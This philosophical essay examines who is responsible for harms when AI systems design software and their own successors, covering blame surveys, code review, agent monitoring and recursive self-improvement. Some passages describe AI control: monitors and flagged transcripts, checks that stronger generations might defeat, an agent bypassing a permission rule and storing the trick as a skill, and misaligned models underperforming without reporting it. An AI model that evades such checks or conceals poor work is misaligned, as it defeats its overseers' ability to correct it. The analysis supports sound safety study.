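Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine might distract people from a designer or company that is at fault. They reply that sometimes nobody else is at fault, and that blaming the machine may occasionally be worth the risk of distraction. To judge how large that risk is, we need to know how people assign blame when a machine is involved.

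Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, analysed answers from 347 people in the United States. They read about a farming company whose robot, Jarvis, manages its potato fields. Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. The simplest version of Jarvis has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more sophisticated version has those concepts too and can form hypotheses about what people are thinking. The most sophisticated also has something like emotions. The story of each version has two possible endings: many people become seriously ill, or nobody does. Each participant read one of the six stories and rated the robot and the company on scales from 1 to 7.

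Participants blamed the two more sophisticated robots much more than the simplest one. Adding emotions made no significant difference, nor did whether anyone became ill. When the robot was more sophisticated, participants also judged the company less reckless and its decision to use the robot less wrong. They seemed to blame the company less as well, but the effect was small and narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

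Kneer and Stuart take this as a sign that people may transfer blame from companies to sophisticated machines. But it is riskier for a company to let a robot with no concept of human health choose the fertiliser, so participants may instead have judged the company less harshly in the other stories because it had been less careless. Researchers could test this by describing the same robot to everyone and varying only whether participants can blame it before they rate the company.

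*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two surveys about bail decisions, with 200 and 194 valid respondents, using real cases from Broward County, Florida. Each respondent considered eight cases, four involving an AI program and four a human judge. The program or judge advised the court in one survey and made the decision in the other. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements about eight kinds of responsibility, such as having the task of protecting a defendant's rights or deserving blame for violating them.

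Respondents assigned more task responsibility to the humans than to the AI programs, and thought the humans had more of the necessary authority and skill. But Lima and colleagues found no significant difference in blame or liability, the kinds of responsibility respondents assigned least to either. So people seem willing to blame an AI program about as much as a human for failing at a job they think is less its responsibility. From a consequentialist point of view this is a poor combination, because people are blaming something they do not expect to prevent the next mistake.

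The bail surveys do not show whether blaming the program protects its developer or the court that used it, because respondents did not rate either one. Failing to find a difference in blame also does not show that the amounts are equal. The respondents were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

The evidence that people will blame machines is therefore better than the evidence that doing so shields companies. But even a small shift in blame could lead to more deaths. Suppose a fault in the triage system will kill ten patients over the next year unless the firm repairs it now (again, the figures are invented). Newspaper criticism of the firm has an 80% chance of prompting the repair, but articles about a reckless AI have only a 50% chance, because readers direct some of their anger at the software. Criticising the firm would then save eight lives on average,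 three more than criticising the AI, and any other benefits of blaming the AI would have to make up for that difference.

Firms can encourage this shift through how they describe their products. Kneer and Stuart advise caution about attributing rich mental states to AI systems, partly for this reason. If the triage firm announces that its system "misjudged" a patient, the hospital can reply by publishing the name of the manager who approved the release and the date by which the firm has promised to repair the system.

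## Who answers for a system when AI did part of the design work?

So far, engineers at the triage firm have chosen the system's training data, written its code and tested it themselves. Suppose the AI model that rates patients can also write software, and the firm has it work on its own next version. A patient dies because of a fault in that version, and the engineers truthfully say that none of them wrote the faulty line of code.

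In self-design, an AI system does part of the work that shapes its own later versions or successors. The degree of self-design may differ between projects at the same company.

| What the AI system does | What people still decide |
|---|---|
| Writes code to a human specification | What the software should do, which tests it must pass, whether to release it |
| Runs experiments towards a human goal | The goal, how to score the results, when to stop |
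| Proposes the experiments | The problem, the scoring, which results to trust |
| Chooses the goals | What the system may see and change, and what reaches the public |
| Builds and trains its successor | Whether to let it start, and whether to use what it builds |

However much of the design work AI did, a consequentialist will look for the human choice that still changes the expected result most. Whoever makes that choice should usually have the task of preventing harm. Whether to blame her if harm occurs also depends on what she could have known and what blaming her would achieve.

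### A bracket that nobody drew

A simpler case involves no self-design. In *Moral responsibility for computationally designed products*, Douglas, Howard and Lacey (2021) consider physical products whose shape comes from a computer program. Engineers have used such programs to make aircraft and car parts much lighter without losing strength, and to design spacecraft antennas. Many of these programs are evolutionary algorithms, which improve designs by imitating natural selection.

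Suppose a designer wants a light bracket to hold a monitor above a hospital bed. The algorithm works like this:

1. It creates a population of random designs and stores each one as a string of numbers, such as widths and thicknesses.
2. It scores each design with a fitness function, a formula for how well the design does its job. If one scores high enough, or the algorithm has run for the maximum number of rounds, it outputs the best design and stops.
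3. Otherwise it selects some designs as parents. Most are high scorers, but it may add a few at random to preserve variety.
4. It makes new designs by combining the numbers of two parents, changing some numbers at random, or both.
5. It replaces some or all of the old designs with the new ones and returns to step 2.

Nobody chooses the final shape, and it may surprise everyone, but people make two decisions that affect every design the algorithm can produce. First, they choose the representation and its bounds, meaning what the numbers stand for and how large or small they can be. If the numbers can describe only flat brackets, the algorithm will never produce a curved one. Second, they choose the fitness function, which scores each design. If it gives the highest score to the lightest bracket that can support a 10 kg monitor, the algorithm will remove any metal that load doesn't require,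 and the bracket may snap when a nurse leans on it.

A design can be dangerous even if the fitness function is right. A software bug may give a useless design a high score. Most simulations also leave out some of the physics, so a bracket that holds in simulation may fail on a real wall. Engineers call this problem the reality gap.

Douglas and colleagues argue that none of this creates a responsibility gap, because three rival approaches to machine responsibility all leave people responsible. Instrumentalists treat the algorithm as a product like any other, so only people can be responsible for what it does. Advocates of machine ethics want to build ethical judgment into machines, but an evolutionary algorithm has no such judgment and only stays within limits that its developers set. Hybrid accounts spread responsibility across people and machines, but still hold the people responsible.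 In one such account, Deborah Johnson argues that the machine helps cause the outcome but cannot be morally responsible for it, because it has no mental states.

Douglas and colleagues then divide responsibility between the designer who uses the algorithm and the developers who wrote it. The designer must explain the failure if she described the job wrongly, perhaps by not accounting for nurses leaning on what she was designing. The developers must explain it if their software modeled the behavior of steel incorrectly. Either is to blame if the explanation reveals negligence.

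This argument shows that somebody can always be asked to answer for the design, but not that somebody is always to blame. Douglas and colleagues accept that the developers are blameless if the bracket breaks because of an unforeseen interaction between its shape and its material. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could reply that this is the kind of case she had in mind.

The developers still have a duty to correct the software, since the failure has exposed a mistake in its model of the world. To a consequentialist, this duty matters more than the absence of blame, because other hospitals may be using the same software to design brackets. If the developers change nothing and a second bracket breaks in the same way, they can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen it.

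### When the system can change its own rules

The bracket algorithm cannot rewrite its own fitness function. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008) asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. The paper was a reply to Floridi and Sanders, who had argued that computers are moral agents or may soon be.

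Grodzinsky and colleagues treat an agent's program as a table that controls its behaviour, and that the agent may be able to modify fully, partly or not at all. If the agent cannot modify the table, they hold that it is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. An agent that can modify the whole table might learn and form something like intentions, and so meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. They conclude that even then the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility".

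A consequentialist can defend this conclusion by pointing out that the designer decided how much of the table the agent could modify. Suppose the triage firm can lock a rule that a nurse must see every patient with chest pain. If the firm leaves the rule open, there is a 10% chance that the system will delete it while trying to improve itself, which would kill 30 patients (all figures here are invented). Locking the rule prevents 0.1 × 30 = 3 expected deaths, but it also stops the system from finding a better rule, which would have saved one life on average. The firm should therefore lock it. If it doesn't, it can't excuse itself by saying that the system deleted the rule, because the firm's decision to leave the rule open leads to two more deaths on average.

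People also decide whether to release such agents. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* points out that if agents that nobody can fairly be held responsible for ever come into use, it will be because people chose to trust certain learning algorithms and to do without practices that make human decision-makers answerable.

### Who wrote the code?

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in June 2026 that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase as of May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By September 2026 it was above 90%, according to a stock-market filing that the Chinese financial site 金融界 describes in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

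The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. For merged code in the third quarter, 金融界 gives a figure of more than 45 times the 2024 average. Engineers did not become 45 times faster at reading code, whether output really grew more than fivefold in a few months or the company counted differently.

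An engineer who asks for the wrong thing can be fully responsible for the result without having written any of the code. If Claude wrote 90% of the code, it doesn't follow that people answer for only the other 10%. That inference divides the outcome into shares, which Parfit criticised as a mistake.

When AI writes code to a human specification, people can prevent harm by improving the specification or by checking the code. Which does more good depends on where the remaining faults come from. Suppose an engineer at the triage firm has 100 hours. She could read the AI-written code and catch a third of the coding faults, or go through the specification with nurses and catch half of its mistakes.

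| | Deaths from coding faults | Deaths from specification mistakes | Lives saved by reading the code | Lives saved by checking the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Later model | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The engineer should read the code when she works with the early model. The later model writes better code, so her task responsibility moves from the code to the specification, and she should talk to the nurses instead. If she keeps reading code out of habit, she will save fewer patients.

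Many programmers already divide the work roughly this way. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People led 70% of the planning decisions and Claude did about 80% of the execution, according to a summary by the Chinese news site DoNews, *Anthropic报告：Claude Code用户编程智能体使用率翻倍* (2026).

### Who chose the problem?

AI systems can also run experiments towards a goal that people have set. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up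 depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training.

This is similar to the bracket case, because people chose the goal and the checks beforehand. Suppose the triage firm tells its AI system to reduce its errors by experimenting on itself. The system produces two candidate versions, which make the following errors per 10,000 patients (the figures are invented).

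| | Patients rated too urgent | Patients wrongly sent home | Score if all errors count equally | Score if sending a patient home wrongly counts 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40 | 6 | 46 | 40 + 120 = 160 |
| Version B | 20 | 9 | 29 | 20 + 180 = 200 |

A lower score is better. If all errors count equally, the system will choose version B, and three more patients in every 10,000 will be sent home when they need urgent care. Whoever chose the scoring caused that difference, even if she never saw either version. If she could have avoided the mistake by asking a doctor which errors are dangerous, she was careless. A more capable AI system would not have corrected her mistake, and might have found a version that scored even better but sent home even more patients who needed urgent care.

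In another Anthropic study, AI agents proposed experiments as well as running them. They worked on an AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the weak supervisor got 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80% (invented figures), the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

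People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic also reports that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. This is much like the reality gap, and it shows why someone must decide which results to trust. If a firm had adopted the agents' method in its products because of the 97%, the person who approved it would have had to explain why she hadn't tried it on a full-sized model first.

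Deciding which experiment to run next also takes judgment. Anthropic tested Claude models' judgment on 129 moments in real research sessions, each just before a researcher went off course. The models saw the work up to that point and said what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model had the better idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

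Suppose a researcher faces equal numbers of both kinds of moment. If she always follows the model's advice, she will improve on her own choice (64 + 20)/2 = 42% of the time. She would do better to follow it only when she is about to go wrong, but people don't usually know when that is. So when AI proposes the experiments, much of her responsibility is to find out when its proposals are better than hers. A firm can help her by recording how her proposals and the AI's turn out.

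### Who sets the goals?

In June 2026, Anthropic thought Claude was still far behind people at choosing goals. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much of the company's research AI performs. Anthropic's main figure was that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026).

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. Anthropic measured this on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, an AI system does most of a task from a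 high-level prompt while people supervise, so someone still has to write the prompt. The ratings also came from Claude, with one instance studying how staff carried out each kind of task and a separate one deciding how automated it was.

Suppose the triage firm goes further and lets its system decide what to improve. The system has good records of waiting times but poor records of missed heart attacks, so it tries to shorten the queue. No person chose this goal, but people chose which records the system could access, what it could change without permission, and whether to use its new version with patients.

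To see which of these choices matters most, suppose there is a 10% chance that a goal the system chooses will lead to a harmful version, which would kill 40 patients if every hospital received it at once. If the firm does nothing, it should expect four deaths. A manager who read the system's plans could reject half of the harmful goals and save two lives on average. If the firm instead tried each version in one hospital first, it would discover the harm after two deaths and save an average of 0.1 × (40 − 2) = 3.8 lives. With these figures, the person who controls the release can prevent more deaths than the person who reads the plans. The firm should probably do both, which would reduce the expected deaths to 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1.

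If the system also built and trained its successor, people might have little left to decide except whether to let it start and whether to stop it.

### Control or only a title?

However much of the design work AI does, somebody still has to approve the result. This is becoming harder, and Anthropic says that human review of code is now a bottleneck in its own work. One of its employees said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

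Suppose the triage firm's AI writes 60,000 lines of code a week. A release manager has to approve all of it, but she can carefully read only 3,000 lines, or 5%. Ten dangerous faults get into the code each year, and she notices half of those in the lines she reads. If she picks the lines at random, she will catch an average of 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 faults a year, or one every four years.

She has very little control. If her director overrules her whenever she objects, she has none, because the firm would release the same software without her. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, her degree of blameworthiness for approving it would then be zero, since refusing would not have made a death less likely. She may still have done something wrong. She knows she hasn't read most of the code, so if she signs a statement that she has reviewed it, she misleads the hospitals that rely on her signature.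 They might have run their own tests if she had told them what she checked.

But nobody needs to read every line to have control. A hospital pharmacist can control the drugs on her shelves without analysing every tablet. Suppose the firm's engineers require the AI to keep the code that sets patients' ratings separate from the rest, in a part short enough for the manager to read. Suppose also that eight of the ten dangerous faults occur in that part. If the manager reads it, she will catch four faults a year, sixteen times as many as before, without working any longer. She could catch more by running each new version on thousands of old cases whose outcomes the hospital knows.

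So whoever decides how the code is organised may have more control over patients' safety than the person who signs the release. If the manager asked for this separation and her director refused because it would slow the AI down, the director should answer for most of the faults the manager then misses.

### Can another AI do the checking?

One option is to have AI review the code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it is merged. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they did any harm. That is useful because Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs. But it is weaker evidence about code that Claude writes, since a reviewer may miss the kinds of mistakes that a similar model makes.

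Adding an automated reviewer can also change how carefully people work. Suppose the triage firm's code contains 30 faults, and a human reviewer working alone would catch half of them.

| Arrangement | Caught by the AI reviewer | Caught by the human reviewer | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| AI first, human equally careful | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI first, human relaxes and catches a fifth | 10 | 4 | 16 |

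If the human reviewer becomes less careful, adding the automated reviewer leaves the firm with one more fault than before. The person who introduced the automated reviewer should have considered this, and she can check whether it is happening by planting a few harmless faults and counting how many the human reviewer finds.

Besides honest mistakes, another reason to check an AI system's work is misalignment, which means the system acts in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic acknowledges that today's models are occasionally misaligned, and a misaligned model might do some of its work badly without reporting it.

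### Who answers for the arrangement?

Companies also have to monitor their AI agents at work, and people see an even smaller share of that activity. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them before they took effect. Another monitor checks the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

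Blaming these reviewers for missing something in the other 99,950 transcripts would make no sense. Suppose 20 of the flagged transcripts each week reveal a serious problem. If the monitor ranks them well, 15 of the 20 might be among the 50 that people read. If its ranking is no better than chance, people will see 50 × 20/100,000 = 0.01 of them a week, or about one every two years. Almost all of the reviewers' control therefore depends on the ranking, and the people who designed it and decided to rely on it are responsible for testing it. They could hide some transcripts with known problems among the rest and see how many reach a reviewer. If they never test the ranking, they can't reasonably use their ignorance of its faults as an excuse.

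Senior managers answer for the arrangement as a whole, because they decide how much design work to delegate to AI and how many people will check it. They are also under the most pressure to check too little, since a slow review delays their products. A consequentialist therefore has good reason to want outsiders to examine the managers' decisions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out one such examination at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The speedup estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks,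 and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. But if improvements do arrive twice as fast and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers will have half as much time for each one.

Outsiders can check only what the company lets them see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the team could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, since faster rivals could make everyone less safe, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

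In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer has an interest in deciding that it hasn't reached such a threshold, so disagreements like this one are valuable even when the immediate danger is small. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Evaluators could do this without any power to delay a release, and Anthropic's managers would then remain responsible for acting on the findings.

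Managers could also commit in advance to limits that depend on how well they can check the work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea of shared measures but described drawbacks of the main one Pachocki suggested.

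The triage firm could adopt a simpler version by letting its AI write only as much new code each week as the staff can properly test. If the director raises this limit to keep up with a competitor, she should have to show that the earlier release will help more patients than the untested code will harm.

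## What becomes of human responsibility if AI systems design their own successors?

As long as the triage firm's AI writes only as much code as the staff can test, people take part in every round of design. Under recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design more capable successors, which would design further successors in turn, and people would eventually no longer take part in every round.

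In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge quoted the passage, including this condition, in *Technological Singularity* (1993). The condition places a heavy responsibility on whoever builds the first machine, because they have to make it docile before the explosion starts.

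For decades, nobody could try having an AI system design its successor. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes how he, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, and improved the model when he asked. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it, but AI companies have much more computing power and can use their best unreleased models.

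In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people, and might never do so. Its co-founder Jack Clark has put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is roughly twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. In early November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic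 already has.

AI progress can be fast without feeding on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) distinguishes the two using the ratio R = χa/σ, where a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. As an invented example, suppose an improvement could make later research 3% more productive, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 2% harder. Then R = 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75, which is below 1, so the effect fades from one development cycle to the next. If the firm developing the system speeds up its reviews so that 80% of the gain survives, R rises to 0.8 × 3/2 = 1.2 and the effect grows.

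A manager could therefore start a self-amplifying process by approving what looks like ordinary streamlining. Burtsev adds that nobody may notice at first, because the growth can begin slowly. It can also begin across an industry when no single laboratory's own work has an R above 1. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the pair has an R of 1.1, though each could truthfully say that its own research was not self-amplifying.

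### Less foresight, more at stake

Taking people out of later rounds of design changes the responsibility of those who start the process, because they can foresee less and more depends on their choices. An engineer can test the system she builds and perhaps the one it builds next, but a system she has never seen will design the twentieth. In ordinary development, people can correct a bad decision about one version when they make the next. If nobody takes part in later rounds, an early mistake may affect every successor.

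These effects may not cancel out, so the engineer may be more responsible than before. Expected harm can be large even when foresight is vague. Suppose one developer knows of a fault that has a 10% chance of killing 50 people. Another cannot name any fault, but has good reason to think there is a 1% chance of losing control of a system that would then kill 100,000. The expected number of deaths is 5 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The second developer therefore has much more reason to be careful, despite knowing less about what will go wrong.

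### Does not knowing the details excuse anyone?

Courts have faced a smaller version of this problem. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. The House of Lords still held the workers' employer liable, because burns were the kind of injury an unguarded lamp might cause.

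A consequentialist would agree that developers can be to blame for a failure they didn't foresee in detail, just as a drug company can be to blame without knowing which patient will have a fatal reaction. A precaution can also work without anyone knowing what will go wrong. A sprinkler puts out fires whatever started them, and the ability to shut down an AI system would help against many failures its developers never imagined.

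It is hard to say what counts as the same kind of danger. Anyone can foresee that "something might go wrong", and if foreseeing that were enough for blame, people would be to blame for every accident. The description has to be specific enough for the developer to know what to do. "Later systems may stop pursuing the aims we gave them, and we may be unable to correct them" seems specific enough, since it gives her a reason to test for changed aims and keep the power to stop.

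AI companies could hardly claim to be unaware of this danger. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement must be "pursued very carefully, if at all". By November he was calling the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company (quoted in Eli Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

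Competitors that kept quiet cannot easily plead ignorance either, because these warnings were public.

Ignorance is a better excuse if the harm is of a kind nobody could describe. Conitzer distinguishes three levels of outcome if AI systems start to improve rapidly by designing their successors. At the first, AI is a much stronger version of today's, which breaks into computers and proves theorems more easily. At the second, it acts widely in the physical world, for instance by running robot factories, but for reasons people can follow. At the third, it thinks in terms that people cannot grasp. Even if it sincerely wanted our opinion, we might be unable to give a useful one, much as a dog cannot advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

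Protecting computer networks is a sensible precaution against the first level but would do little about the third. If a third-level system caused a harm that nobody had the concepts to anticipate, it would be unfair to blame its makers for not guarding against that particular harm. They could still be to blame for starting a process whose results they knew they might not understand. A developer might reply that she reasonably expected only the first level. Conitzer notes that Anthropic, in its own account of the process, stresses bottlenecks such as the decades it can take to learn what a drug does. But he does not know how anyone would show that the third level will not happen, and a developer who assumes without an argument that it won't has a weak excuse.

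### Twenty generations

Much can depend on an early choice. Suppose, using a number invented for illustration, that each generation of AI has a 95% chance of keeping the intended aims when it designs the next. The chance that the aims survive 20 generations is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Now suppose a check catches and repairs 80% of failures before the next generation begins. The chance of an unrepaired failure falls from 5% to 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% per generation, so the aims survive 20 generations with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

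| Generations | Aims survive without the check | Aims survive with the check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 18 points |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 46 points |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 54 points |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 36 points |

A manager who drops the check to save time may consider only the next model, where the loss is four percentage points. If 20 generations will follow her decision, the loss is 46 percentage points. The loss grows with the length of the chain up to about 40 generations, then shrinks because even chains with the check have often failed by then.

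In this calculation, checking only one generation, whichever it is, raises the chance of success after 20 generations from 36% to just 37%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from repeating the check every generation, so the main responsibility falls on whoever can make it a permanent part of the process.

This assumes that every generation has the same chance of failing, that failures are independent, that nobody repairs a failure the check has missed, and that the check works equally well in every generation. Each assumption could be wrong. For example, if better systems are also better at preserving aims, so that the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves each generation, the aims survive 20 generations about 90% of the time without any check.

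Other changes make things worse. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe how a failure can spread. A coding agent finds a way around a permission rule, gets a high score for finishing its task, and stores the trick as a reusable skill. A later model that trains on the agent's work may learn the same trick. They also warn that developers may reinforce an evaluator's blind spots if they revise it using outputs it has already approved.

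If systems from the eleventh generation on can defeat the check, it works for only ten generations, and the aims survive with probability 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰, or about 54%. The director who started the process may still believe that the figure is 82%, because the check performed well whenever people tested it. She would then accept a 46% risk of losing the aims while thinking it was 18%. Whether she is to blame depends on whether she had any good reason to think that a check designed for weak systems would work on strong ones.

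### Can anyone estimate results this distant?

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good ones. James Lenman raised a more general worry in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, whose descendant a hundred generations later is Adolf Hitler. Ordinary acts can affect who meets whom and which children are born, and these effects spread for as long as there are people. The results we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman argued that if an act's rightness depends on all its results, we have almost no idea which acts are right, and it is hard to see how we could blame anyone for choosing wrongly.

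Judging acts by their expected results answers part of this. Suppose an act saves five lives now, and its distant effects are equally likely to save a thousand lives or lead to a thousand deaths. The distant effects add 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 0 to the expected number of lives saved, which is still five. Lenman doubted that ignorance entitles us to treat the two possibilities as equally likely. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), thought that it does when we have no more reason to expect one than the other. The bandit had no more reason to think that sparing the woman would produce a tyrant than that it would prevent one.

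Greaves thought the harder cases were those where we have real reasons to expect large distant effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. She called this complex cluelessness. Starting recursive self-improvement is such a case. It might lead to cures for most diseases or to a permanent loss of human control, and these possibilities aren't symmetrical, so we can't simply cancel them out. We can represent our uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If starting looks good at one end of the range and terrible at the other, we can't use expected value to decide whether to start.

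It can still settle narrower questions. Suppose we know only that each generation keeps the intended aims with a probability between 0.90 and 0.99. Without the check, the chance that they survive 20 generations is between 12% and 82%, a range so wide that it is almost useless as a forecast. But the check raises that chance from 12% to 67% at the bottom of the range and from 82% to 96% at the top, and it adds at least 14 points on every estimate. If a gain of that size outweighs the check's drawbacks, we can hold a manager responsible for dropping the check without knowing whether she should have started the chain of successors at all.

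This reply has limits. If running the check would slow the company down and let a much less careful rival get ahead, dropping it might be better on some reasonable estimates, and the company would again be clueless about which choice is better. A consequentialist could then say that the company should try to find out more before doing anything it cannot undo. That is often good advice, though waiting has distant effects too. In some cases a consequentialist may have to admit that neither option is clearly better, and that a person who chose either in good faith is not to blame.

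### The last step that people take

Many people who work on AI safety hope AI will solve much of the problem. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and a capable system might do this research faster than people can. Conitzer thinks AI can help, but that fully automating alignment research is "a contradiction in terms". If people build an AI system to do all the remaining alignment work, then building that system is the last alignment work people do. What it does afterwards follows from how well they did that work, and if they failed to align the combined system with humanity, no later human decision can correct the failure.

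He allows one possible exception. If the system could faithfully simulate human beings and consult them, people would in a sense still be contributing, but nobody can do this now. A less faithful simulation would depend on what the system had learned about people, and the last human step was partly meant to ensure that it had learned the right things.

Conitzer doubts that it would mean much for companies to keep people involved by asking them to approve each new generation of AI systems. He points out that even judges, who know bail decisions well, may be reluctant to go against a simple program that labels someone high-risk. People would find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues that a more capable successor is safe. If they approve whatever it recommends because they cannot follow the argument, they made their last real decision before that approval.

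The final step therefore deserves more care than an ordinary release, roughly in proportion to the harm that later correction would have prevented. If the triage firm expects to catch 90% of the serious faults in a new version within a month, releasing it too early is a mistake that people can mostly repair. If nobody will ever be able to repair the version, the same faults do ten times as much harm, even before they spread to any successor. Conitzer calls relying on automated alignment to keep people safe a "Hail Mary", though he thinks it would be better than nothing if the process were going to start anyway. At an event in October 2026, he joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which starting the process would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that AI did not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded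 that the members had different scenarios in mind, and that nobody yet knows how to think clearly about the choice.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

A company might accept all of this but argue that refusing is pointless because a rival will start the process anyway. Williams's George heard the same argument about the weapons job. Conitzer tests the argument with a game in which two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it, and each start causes expected damage r to both players. In the table, the first payoff in each cell is yours.

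| | The other starts | The other does not start |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| You do not start | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Starting changes your own payoff by 1 − r whatever the other player does, so a self-interested player starts unless r exceeds 1. If r is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players start and get −1/2 each, although each would have got 0 if neither had started.

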